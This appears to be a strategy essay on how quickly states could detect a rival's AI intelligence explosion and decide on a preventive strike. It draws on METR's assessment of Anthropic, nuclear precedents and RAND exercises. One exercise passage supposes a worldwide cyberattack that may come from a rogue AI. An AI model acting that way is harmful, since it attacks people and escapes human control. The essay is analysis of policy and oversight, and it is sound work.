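A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector has no equivalent of the last column, so its time runs out much sooner. Even a nuclear power might not know which row describes its rival. A rival that could track every submarine would be unlikely to reveal it, so the nuclear power might keep relying on a deterrent that no longer worked.

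### How large the leads are

Being first to automate AI research gives a state little advantage if its rival does the same a day later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI development as a series of numbered capability levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, yet there may be no level at which a state could dominate a rival one level below. On this view, a decisive advantage depends on the capability gap between the two states.

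The best publicly available AI systems are currently months apart. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

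The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. All of these figures also leave out the models that companies keep for internal use. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government would need to see these internal models to know how far ahead its rival was.

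An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of three months into a much larger one. At the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden take as their median, the leader would make two years' worth of software progress, at today's pace, in the three months before its rival automated research. At their upper figure of 32, it would make eight years' worth. Once the rival accelerated too, it might remain only three months behind, but with AI that was years behind at today's pace. Generous and colleagues also suggest that a lead of several months could give a massive strategic advantage. The gap would narrow again as the leader's progress slowed, so the leader might have only a limited time to convert its better AI into military power.

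The leader could also lose its advantage to theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five protects against top-priority operations by the most capable states. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes would bring a company to level four or five. A rival that stole the AI's weights could nearly close the gap at once if it had the chips to run the AI and the skill to keep improving it.

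## What a rival could detect, and how late

An intruder who can steal an AI's weights can also read the laboratory's internal records and see how much of the research still needs people. A state without that access has to rely on outward signs. Some of these appear long before an intelligence explosion could begin, others months after it has started, and nearly all have innocent explanations.

### Buildings, chips and electricity

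Data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to find. Satellite photographs show the foundations, cooling equipment and power lines going up, usually months before the machines run anything. A rival can use the photographs to estimate how much computing the owner will have, but not what the owner will do with it. Heat and electricity use show how hard the machines are working. Customer demand rises and falls over the day, so a load that stays flat through the night might point to training or automated research, though companies also fill the quiet hours with routine work.

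Chip purchases give similarly early notice through trade data, company accounts and suppliers who talk. They also indicate capacity, not use. A state that expects tighter export controls may stockpile chips it does not yet need, which from abroad would look much like preparation for a race.

A company that hands its research to AI will want to run as many AI researchers as it can, and the quickest way to get the chips is to take them from paying customers. Within weeks, outsiders might notice slower answers, tighter usage limits, higher prices or a postponed product. These signs are more informative than a new building because they reflect how the company uses its chips. But a popular new product or a late delivery of chips would have the same effects. A company with a growing supply of chips could also give all the new ones to research without taking any from customers.

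If the change is purely in software, it may leave no physical sign. Suppose a data centre is already running 10,000 AI researchers at full load. At the 11-day doubling time in Davidson and Houlden's median case, software improves about eightfold in a month, and the same chips can then run 80,000. The company has bought nothing, the building is no larger and the electricity bill is the same, so satellite photographs from the beginning and end of the month would match.

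### People, publications and spies

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for reactions to his own work on uranium and found that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. By then the British had been studying one for about two years. A rival watching for the same sign in AI research would find it hard to notice a little more secrecy, because the leading companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

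A developer can stop publishing research more easily than it can hide what its staff do. Researchers might stop attending conferences, move to a guarded site or resign in alarm, and a rival could learn of this within weeks. Their beliefs about their own work are less reliable evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how its own staff used AI was little evidence of the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the questions, and noted that people find it difficult to answer such surveys accurately. A spy who overhears one engineer saying that AI does most of the work has even weaker evidence.

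Leaks can reveal that a company has models much better than its products. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The public already knew that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models had caused security incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A famous proof or an accident shows that a model can do at least that much, but not how soon the next model will arrive, and a state that wanted to hide its progress would not publish the proof.

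A rival can learn more from espionage inside the laboratory than from any other method. Training records, internal test scores and logs of what the AI researchers are doing would show whether people still direct the work. A source already in place could pass these on within days or weeks, but recruiting one or breaking into a well-defended network can take far longer. The laboratory could plant false records, or the source might see only one team's work and mistake it for the whole.

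### Arnold's objection to MAIM

Deterrence by sabotage works only if each state can tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China probably could not, and that they could either raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was surging ahead and order sabotage, when China was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence unopposed.

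Arnold's main complaint is that MAIM relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, new architectures and better ways of learning from data could matter just as much. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies did on theirs. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 is a weaker example of hidden progress than it seems, because officials could have read about it beforehand. DeepSeek had previewed it in November 2024 and published a detailed account of the underlying model in December. The surprise does show that a government can have the evidence and still fail to understand it.

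Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too quickly for spies to report and analysts to interpret. The work is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories and several in Europe, which gives an intelligence service more to watch. The number of laboratories may matter less for an intelligence explosion than for AI in general, since only a few companies have enough chips to run one. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI tools will help with verification if development later becomes more dispersed. Arnold replies that those tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

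Finally, spying can make matters worse. An agent who copies files to measure a rival's progress has also stolen them, and the rival cannot know whether the purpose was monitoring or theft. Each state would also have a reason to understate its own progress to avoid sabotage. Arnold still regards MAIM as a useful starting point, and recommends tracking talent, energy and algorithms as well as hardware, with clear thresholds for action.

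### How little outsiders saw in 2026

A good test of Arnold's argument came a year later, when Anthropic let METR study it from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

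METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, so a foreign analyst who tracked only Anthropic's chips would have had no reason to suspect anything. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, so Anthropic had not reached automated AI research. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

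Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. This is a commercial version of Arnold's problem with espionage, because the data that would show a rival how fast Anthropic is moving would also help the rival catch up.

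METR's access did not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. A spy who stole the same files would have the same difficulty interpreting them, without the help of METR's fifteen interviews. METR also did not see everything. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

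An outsider who measures only the models can also underestimate how far automation has gone, because they would see progress double when the research labour behind it had grown perhaps tenfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's figure. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. If compute grows as before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

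Even a publicly visible acceleration may have an ordinary cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 shows in public benchmark data. Progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by trial and error to work through problems in steps. Anthropic might simply have benefited from the same method a year later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration at first, but its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace are redacted. A foreign government with only the public data could not tell with much confidence whether the acceleration came from this training method or from AI itself, and only the latter would be a reason for alarm.

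### The gap between internal and public models

Much of what outsiders know comes from testing the models that companies release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument no longer holds once METR's data on internal models are included.

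METR's chart also helps estimate roughly how far public models lag behind internal ones. It uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) calculates that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one between late February and late September 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a trend of 29 points a year on the same chart, which makes 5 points about nine weeks of progress. The true gap is somewhat longer, because the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a small team would have had it earlier.

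A nine-week gap matters little when progress is slow, but at the eightfold speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's median case, it would hide well over a year of software progress at the earlier pace. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen in calendar time too. Releasing a model requires safeguards, legal work, agreements with cloud companies, and extra training for tasks such as designing slides, which a model used for AI research does not need. A company close to superintelligence might decide that the revenue was not worth the distraction. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do so, foreign analysts will lose one of their best sources just as it becomes most valuable.

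The public models are also getting harder to assess, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) points out for the abilities that matter for AI research. Once models score close to full marks on a test, it can no longer measure how fast they are improving.

Official statements do not give much earlier warning. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was more hesitant in a confidential version, where it put its central estimate of the speedup just under twofold and thought the true figure might well be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early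 warning threshold, but METR did not publish that judgement until 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Even this warning depended on Anthropic inviting outside evaluators in and letting them publish their disagreement, which a secret state programme would not do.

### Two nuclear programmes

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Scientists traced the dust to a bomb, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The United States could detect this single event very quickly because its air force had recently begun regular sampling flights and because a nuclear explosion scatters debris across the world.

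The forecast was much worse. In July 1949, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest. It repeated those dates on 20 September, three weeks after the test, while scientists elsewhere in the government were finishing their analysis of the dust. American officials knew that a Soviet programme existed but misjudged its speed, partly because a physical indicator, uranium ore, misled them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years, partly because he believed they lacked good ore. He underestimated their supply, and Soviet spies had also brought home the design of the American plutonium bomb. An analyst who estimates a rival's AI progress from its chips could similarly undercount the chips or miss stolen algorithms.

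Syria's nuclear reactor shows how long a project can stay secret even when it involves a large building in open country. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that construction had begun in 2001, with North Korean help. By 2005 they had indications of a joint project in the region and had found a large building in satellite photographs that they could not explain. The Syrians had disguised the reactor's shape with extra walls and a false roof, and had built no cooling tower. The building's purpose became clear only in early 2007, when Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside. The detection lag was about six years, and by then the reactor was nearly finished. Israel bombed it that September.

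An intelligence explosion would resemble the Syrian case more than the Soviet test. It would give off nothing like radioactive dust, and rivals could see the building without knowing its purpose. Experts recognised the Syrian reactor's shape as soon as they saw the photographs, but those who saw an AI laboratory's records might disagree about what was happening there, as METR's experience suggests.

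### Why detection might still come early

Unlike Syria or the Soviet Union, AI companies have to recruit customers. They advertise their models, compete for staff and court investors. Anthropic, now a listed company, must also disclose risks to shareholders in filings that any foreign embassy can read. Cotra reports that in a filing in early November 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

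Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expects China to notice an American intelligence explosion in time, because China has capable spies and strong reasons to use them, and American AI projects are probably not secure enough to keep them out. Arnold also calls American security shockingly lax, and he thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to penetrate because of their close ties to the state. Washington might therefore take longer to detect an intelligence explosion in China than Beijing would take to detect one in the United States. Chinese companies release many open models that anyone can study, but these reveal little about whatever the companies hold back.

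Delaney adds that AI progress has so far been fairly steady, so a sudden jump would be surprising. Het says that a takeoff lasting months or years would be visible in its early stages as companies scaled up automation. A rival might have credible evidence before the explosion began. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's own figures and found that Claude could be leading its internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts give a rival time to place its spies and prepare its options. But a rival cannot tell from them when the explosion has started, and they can be far off, as the CIA's estimate of 1953 was.

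A state may follow every step of a rival's gradual progress and still never decide that one step is the one that matters because, as Delaney notes, there is no obvious line to cross. He also thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so Chinese spies could send an accurate report to leaders who doubt its importance. The American government has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting in the US Capitol where panellists thought the government lacked the capacity to respond to more general and autonomous AI. Participants also found existing benchmarks poorly suited to judging strategic risk. The Federation suggested defining signposts in advance, such as the ability to automate research and development.

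The evidence supports only rough estimates of the detection lag, and they depend mostly on what the watching state can see:

| Best evidence available | Rough detection lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A spy or intrusion already inside the laboratory | A few weeks | The records exist at once, but someone has to copy and interpret them |
| Public models, leaks and company statements | Three months to a year | The nine-week release gap, plus the months of data needed to see a trend |
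| Buildings, chips and electricity alone | Possibly no detection before the decisive advantage | A software explosion need not change any of them |

The upper end of the middle row comes from Anthropic's acceleration, which began around October 2025 and which METR publicly confirmed thirteen months later. A much sharper acceleration would be noticeable sooner, provided the company was still releasing models. The first row assumes that security stays as weak as it is now. A laboratory that expected an intelligence explosion would have good reason to tighten security beforehand, and a rival that lost its inside source would drop to one of the lower rows.

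## How long governments take to decide on a preventive strike

A government with credible evidence of a rival's intelligence explosion still has to check the evidence and decide what to do. The closest precedents are nuclear. Since 1960, several governments have learned that an adversary was working towards a nuclear weapon, or placing nuclear missiles within range, and have considered attacking. The table dates each case from the first evidence that the government's leaders had good reason to believe. Historians could reasonably choose other starting dates for some cases.

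| Case | First credible evidence | Decision | Action | What used up most of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's nuclear programme (US) | December 1960 | 15 September 1964 | No strike | Poor intelligence, dissent, approaches to Moscow |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba (US) | 15 October 1962 | 20 October 1962 | Blockade from 24 October | Argument over an air strike |
| Osirak reactor in Iraq (Israel) | 1975 | 28 October 1980 | Strike on 7 June 1981 | Diplomacy, sabotage, dissent, preparation |
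| Syrian reactor (US) | April 2007 | July 2007 | No strike | Verification, doubts about a weapons programme |
| Syrian reactor (Israel) | March 2007 | 5 September 2007 | Strike that night | Waiting for Washington, preparing for war |
| Iran's nuclear sites (US) | 2009, for the site at Fordow | June 2025 | Strike on 22 June 2025 | Diplomacy, sanctions, weapon development |
| Iran (US) | As above | February 2026 | Attack from 28 February 2026 | Negotiation |

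### China's bomb, 1960–64

The American debate about China's bomb is the best documented of these cases. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs it from declassified records. In December 1960, an American intelligence estimate confirmed that China had a nuclear programme and gave 1963 as the most probable year for a first test. Air Force planners thought a test was possible by late 1961, according to a memorandum published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). In January 1963, President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese programme were the two issues foremost in Kennedy's mind, but the government took another 20 months to decide whether to strike.

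The United States spent much of that time trying to find out what China was building. Analysts had photographs from spy planes and satellites, but they assumed the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had. They mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was too small to produce weapons-grade material, when it was months from producing enough for a bomb. If the United States had attacked in 1963 on this evidence, it might have concentrated on the wrong plant.

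The military needed months to answer each request. In February 1963, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how to pressure China into signing a nuclear test ban. In their reply of 29 April, the Chiefs called overt force unrealistic and warned of retaliation, though they thought Soviet cooperation would improve the chances of success. On 31 July, the Pentagon asked for a plan for a conventional air attack. The Chiefs finished the plan in mid-December, but it required so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

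Kennedy also wanted a partner. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, and an American envoy raised it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in July, but neither Soviet official was interested. In September, the son of Taiwan's president came to Washington and offered commandos. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying them. Remembering the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, he also asked for better intelligence first.

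Meanwhile, a State Department planner named Robert Johnson questioned whether a Chinese bomb was worth a war. By October 1963, he had argued in a 100-page study that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. A second State Department study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (April 1964), examined a preventive attack. Johnson wrote that an attack might miss sites that American intelligence had not found, and that it could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years. The study's distribution list included nearly twenty officials at the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the arms control agency and the White House. Bundy, who leaned towards force, complained that a summary of Johnson's views on a nuclear China "defused the issue too much".

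Johnson was the first person on the civilian side to analyse an attack in detail. If Kennedy had been forced to decide in the summer of 1963, he would have had the alarming forecasts but not most of the arguments against acting on them.

The final decision took a day. On 15 September 1964, four senior advisers met and recommended against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and President Lyndon Johnson agreed that afternoon. Johnson was weeks away from an election and campaigning as the candidate of peace. The advisers also wanted to ask the Soviet Union about joint action once more, and Bundy raised the idea with the Soviet ambassador on 25 September, again without success.

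An American strike ordered on 15 September 1964 could still have damaged China's nuclear plants, but it would probably have come too late to prevent the first bomb. Chinese workers had assembled the test device on 19 August. The CIA estimated that month that China's test site could be ready within two months, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* recounts that the agency expected no test before the end of the year because it thought China lacked the material. On 15 October, CIA scientists revised their view and expected a test within six to eight months. China tested the bomb the next day, and the debris showed that it contained uranium.

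### Five days in October 1962

The same government moved much faster when the deadline was obvious. On 15 October 1962, analysts identified Soviet nuclear missiles in photographs that a spy plane had taken over Cuba the day before. Kennedy saw the evidence the next morning, and analysts told him the missiles could be fully operational within about two weeks. On 20 October, he chose a naval blockade over an air strike. He announced it two days later, and it took effect on 24 October.

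Verification took so little time because the photographs showed missiles of a known type on launch sites of a known layout. Kennedy's advisers spent most of the five days arguing about the response. On the first day, most favoured an air strike. Over the following days, some objected that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor and that the Soviet Union might retaliate in Berlin. On 21 October, the general who would have commanded the strike told Kennedy that it would destroy at most about 90% of the known missiles, and Kennedy confirmed the blockade. That December, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours.

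The decision was also faster because the government had already done some of the work. In August, before anyone had seen a missile, Kennedy ordered a study of ways to eliminate any nuclear launch sites in Cuba. The armed forces had plans for air strikes and an invasion, and had begun to raise their readiness in early October. Legal and diplomatic work went on alongside the military preparations. The Organization of American States, whose support gave the blockade a legal basis, voted for it the day after Kennedy's speech.

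### Israel and two reactors

Israel had years to prepare its attack on Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that France agreed to supply in 1975. It also had a deadline, because bombing an operating reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli diplomats tried to persuade France to cancel or change the deal. In April 1979, saboteurs, widely thought to be Israeli agents, blew up reactor parts at a French port, which delayed the project but didn't stop it.

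Prime Minister Menachem Begin first discussed the reactor with his cabinet in August 1978. The heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, opposed an attack, as did the deputy prime minister. The cabinet approved it by ten to six on 28 October 1980. Pilots trained over the winter while the government waited for a suitable date. Begin chose 10 May 1981, then postponed the attack when the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, wrote asking him to call it off. The letter showed that the secret had spread. The aircraft attacked on 7 June. Israel estimated that the reactor could have started operating as early as July.

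The Syrian reactor left much less time. Mossad obtained its photographs of the inside in March 2007, and Israel showed them to the American government in April. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies soon agreed that the site was a nuclear reactor, but they had low confidence that Syria was running a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. After the false reports of weapons in Iraq, Bush was unwilling to attack on that basis. He told Olmert in July that he preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force.

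The Americans spent about three months on the case even though they already had the most important photographs. They found it easier to confirm what the building was than to agree on what Syria meant to do with it. A government studying a rival's AI laboratory could face the same problem if its analysts confirmed that AI was doing the research but disagreed about whether this would lead to a decisive advantage.

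Israel took almost two more months. Its new defence minister, Ehud Barak, wanted to prepare better, and the army had to be ready in case Syria responded with war. The reactor was close to completion, and officials in two countries knew the secret, so a leak could have let Syria defend the site. On 5 September, Israel's security cabinet approved the attack and left the timing to Olmert and two ministers, and the aircraft took off that night.

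### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2009, American planners began to study an attack on Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant under a mountain. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later said that one officer and a teammate had worked on this target for more than 15 years. During that time, the military developed and tested a bomb heavy enough to reach the plant, while successive presidents relied on sanctions and negotiation.

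The last stage of the American decision to strike Iran in 2025 was short. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, after preparations that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered the previous November. On 19 June, the White House said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. American bombers struck Fordow and two other sites about two days later. Trump did not ask Congress for authorisation. He also dismissed his intelligence agencies' judgement in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, which saved the time that President Bush had spent on similar doubts in 2007.

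In February 2026, Trump went much further, ordering a full-scale attack on Iran. Ten days before the attack, Ravid (2026), in *Trump moves closer to a major war with Iran*, reported that there was little public debate about what could be the most consequential American military action in a decade. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account of the decision. Days before giving the order, Trump asked the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, whether it was the right move. Gabbard warned that Iran would probably close the Strait of Hormuz and strike American forces, and that killing its supreme leader could bring a harder-line government to power. Military leaders warned of casualties and depleted stockpiles. Netanyahu and senior aides saw a rare opportunity. Vice President Vance argued for negotiation, according to Ynet's Hebrew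 edition.

The attack began on 28 February. Trump had said the war would last no more than six weeks, but it was still going on nearly six months later, and Iran was attacking ships in the strait. The account relies largely on unnamed officials, some of whom may want credit for being right. If it is accurate, the dissent reached Trump in time but hardly slowed the decision. A president can hear objections within days. They took longer in 1963 and 1964 mainly because officials still had to work them out.

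Once forces are in place, a leader can also change course within hours. In June 2026, American forces were three hours from another strike on Iran when Trump called it off and announced an impending deal, according to an NBC report relayed in Israel National News' *US was three hours from striking Iran before Trump called it off* (2026). Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US army was reportedly only hours from striking Iran* said the cancellation surprised the military even more than Trump's earlier announcement of the strikes. By early August, Trump had planned and halted yet another attack, according to Madhani and Magdy's *Trump planned ‘biggest attack since World War II’ before halting Iran strikes* (2026).

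### What the dates can and cannot tell

Long preparation preceded most of the quick decisions. The next table separates the two.

| Case | Work done beforehand | Final round of deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | 20 months of intelligence work, military plans and policy studies | One day |
| Cuba, 1962 | Contingency plans, some ordered in August | Five days |
| Osirak, 1980 | More than two years of cabinet discussion and planning | One vote, then seven months of waiting |
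| Syria, 2007 (Israel) | Six months of diplomacy and military preparation | One cabinet meeting |
| Iran, 2025 (US) | About 16 years of target studies and weapon development | Eight or nine days after Israel attacked |
| Iran, 2026 (US) | The same, plus experience from the 2025 strikes | At least several days |

A government that discovered an intelligence explosion tomorrow would have done little of the work listed in the middle column. It might have files on the rival's data centres, but its officials probably would not have agreed on which ones mattered or what attacking them would achieve.

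The long cases may overstate how much time governments need, because in most of them leaders believed they had time, so they tried other methods first and waited for better evidence. Israel attacked both reactors shortly before they were due to start, which suggests that the timing depended more on the construction schedule than on how fast the cabinet could decide. Under a shorter deadline, Israel would probably have decided sooner, perhaps with worse intelligence and less training.

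The record is also incomplete, because rejected proposals are harder to find than actual strikes. A proposal that a president rejects in conversation may leave no record, or only a file that stays secret for decades. In 1988, McGeorge Bundy dismissed the discussions about China as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but records declassified later showed how much planning there had been. Other governments may have considered an attack and quickly dropped the idea, and including those cases would lower the typical decision time.

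A bigger difference is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, while the United States and China, which have the leading AI programmes, do. Cuba is the only case in the table where an attack would have killed soldiers of a nuclear superpower, and Kennedy chose the blockade instead. A leader considering a strike on Chinese or American soil would have even more reason to look for alternatives, and might never decide to attack.

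### Rehearsals

RAND's Day After AGI exercises suggest how officials might argue in such a crisis. In October 2025, Predd and colleagues reported on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company told them it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI and asked for direct government support.

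Players had to judge whether either technical claim was true before they chose a response. They also disagreed about what China would gain by getting there first, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage would last. Those who worried most about falling behind China favoured slowing its progress or speeding up America's. Others saw AI itself as the greater danger and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

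The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A government that believes time is short could therefore skip the steps that might show it is wrong. In the real debate of 1963, such steps produced Robert Johnson's studies.

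In a second scenario, Robot Insurgency, players faced a worldwide cyberattack that might have come from China, terrorists or a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four runs, players wanted incompatible responses depending on who they thought was responsible. They asked for faster analysis and for a detailed plan written before the crisis, but such a plan would have saved time only after they had identified the attacker.

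*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the simulated crisis, and the governments relied on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them. A government investigating a foreign rival could not count on getting even that much information.

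None of these exercises measures how long a real decision would take. According to Girven, who works on them at RAND, each lasts two hours, and by October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations. A simulated staff gives the players their options, and nobody has to wait for intelligence or for an ally's reply. The players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. The exercise that CNAS recommends, on stopping a Chinese AGI programme, would be closer to the real decision.

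### Who decides, and what cannot be hurried

In the United States, the president decides whether to launch a preventive strike. Normally, a committee of deputies prepares the options, and the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that RAND simulates, makes a recommendation. The order then goes through the defense secretary to a military commander. A president can skip both committees, but may then decide without hearing from the people who understand the evidence and the likely retaliation.

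American law seldom adds much time to the decision. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have ordered limited strikes without asking it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and limits the operation to 60 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the period. For covert action, the president must sign a written finding and inform members of Congress, normally beforehand, though in an emergency the president can inform only eight senior members. Lawyers can prepare most of this legal work in advance.

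International law could also delay a strike. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Few would extend it to a strike on a research programme based on what its owner might do later. A president could still order the strike, but allies might refuse the use of their bases or airspace, and the government could spend weeks trying to persuade them.

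In Beijing, the decision would rest mainly with Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The party's Politburo Standing Committee would probably discuss it. The national legislature formally decides questions of war and peace, but it would not delay a decision by the party leadership. By the end of January 2026, purges had reduced the military commission to two members, including Xi. A smaller group can agree faster, but it may also contain nobody willing to tell Xi that the evidence is weak.

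Outsiders know little about how China's leaders would handle such a crisis, but the country's intervention in Korea in 1950 is a useful precedent. At the start of October, Mao Zedong favoured sending troops, but many colleagues had doubts. They argued for several days, then paused when Stalin would not promise immediate air cover. Chinese troops crossed the border in force on 19 October, less than three weeks after the debate began. Again, much of the preparation came earlier, because China had been gathering an army near the border since July.

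Any government can easily do some of the work in advance. Staff can write option papers, keep target lists current and draft public statements. American officials had Johnson's statement on the Chinese bomb ready weeks before the test. Governments can also decide beforehand who will attend the meetings and which experts to call.

Independent confirmation is much harder to speed up. If the first report comes from one spy, analysts need a second source that could not have copied the first or fallen for the same deception. They may have to wait until another agent can make contact safely, and extra staff in Washington or Beijing would not shorten that wait. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that specialists would then need time to argue over what the evidence meant.

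A leader also needs time to hear the case against an attack. AI could draft that case in minutes and model thousands of possible responses overnight. But ministers would still have to decide whether to trust the analysis, and a leader risking nuclear war would probably want to hear people they know debate the decision in person. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers needed most of a week for this, even though they had clear photographs and worked almost without interruption.

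A state that seeks another government's help with a strike may have to wait for that government to decide. The United States sought Moscow's help against China over 16 months without getting it, and Israel waited about three months for Bush's answer. A state with the means to act alone can avoid this delay, but it would then face the retaliation alone.

Judging by these cases, a government with prepared options and an agreed standard of evidence might verify a report and decide in one to three weeks. One week is close to the Cuban timetable and assumes evidence almost as clear as those photographs. An unprepared government would more plausibly need about three months, as the Americans did over Syria, and longer if its experts disagreed about whether the rival's AI was dangerous. A single leader could decide in a day on the first report, but would skip most of the verification.

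## How long an attack on an AI programme takes and how much delay it buys

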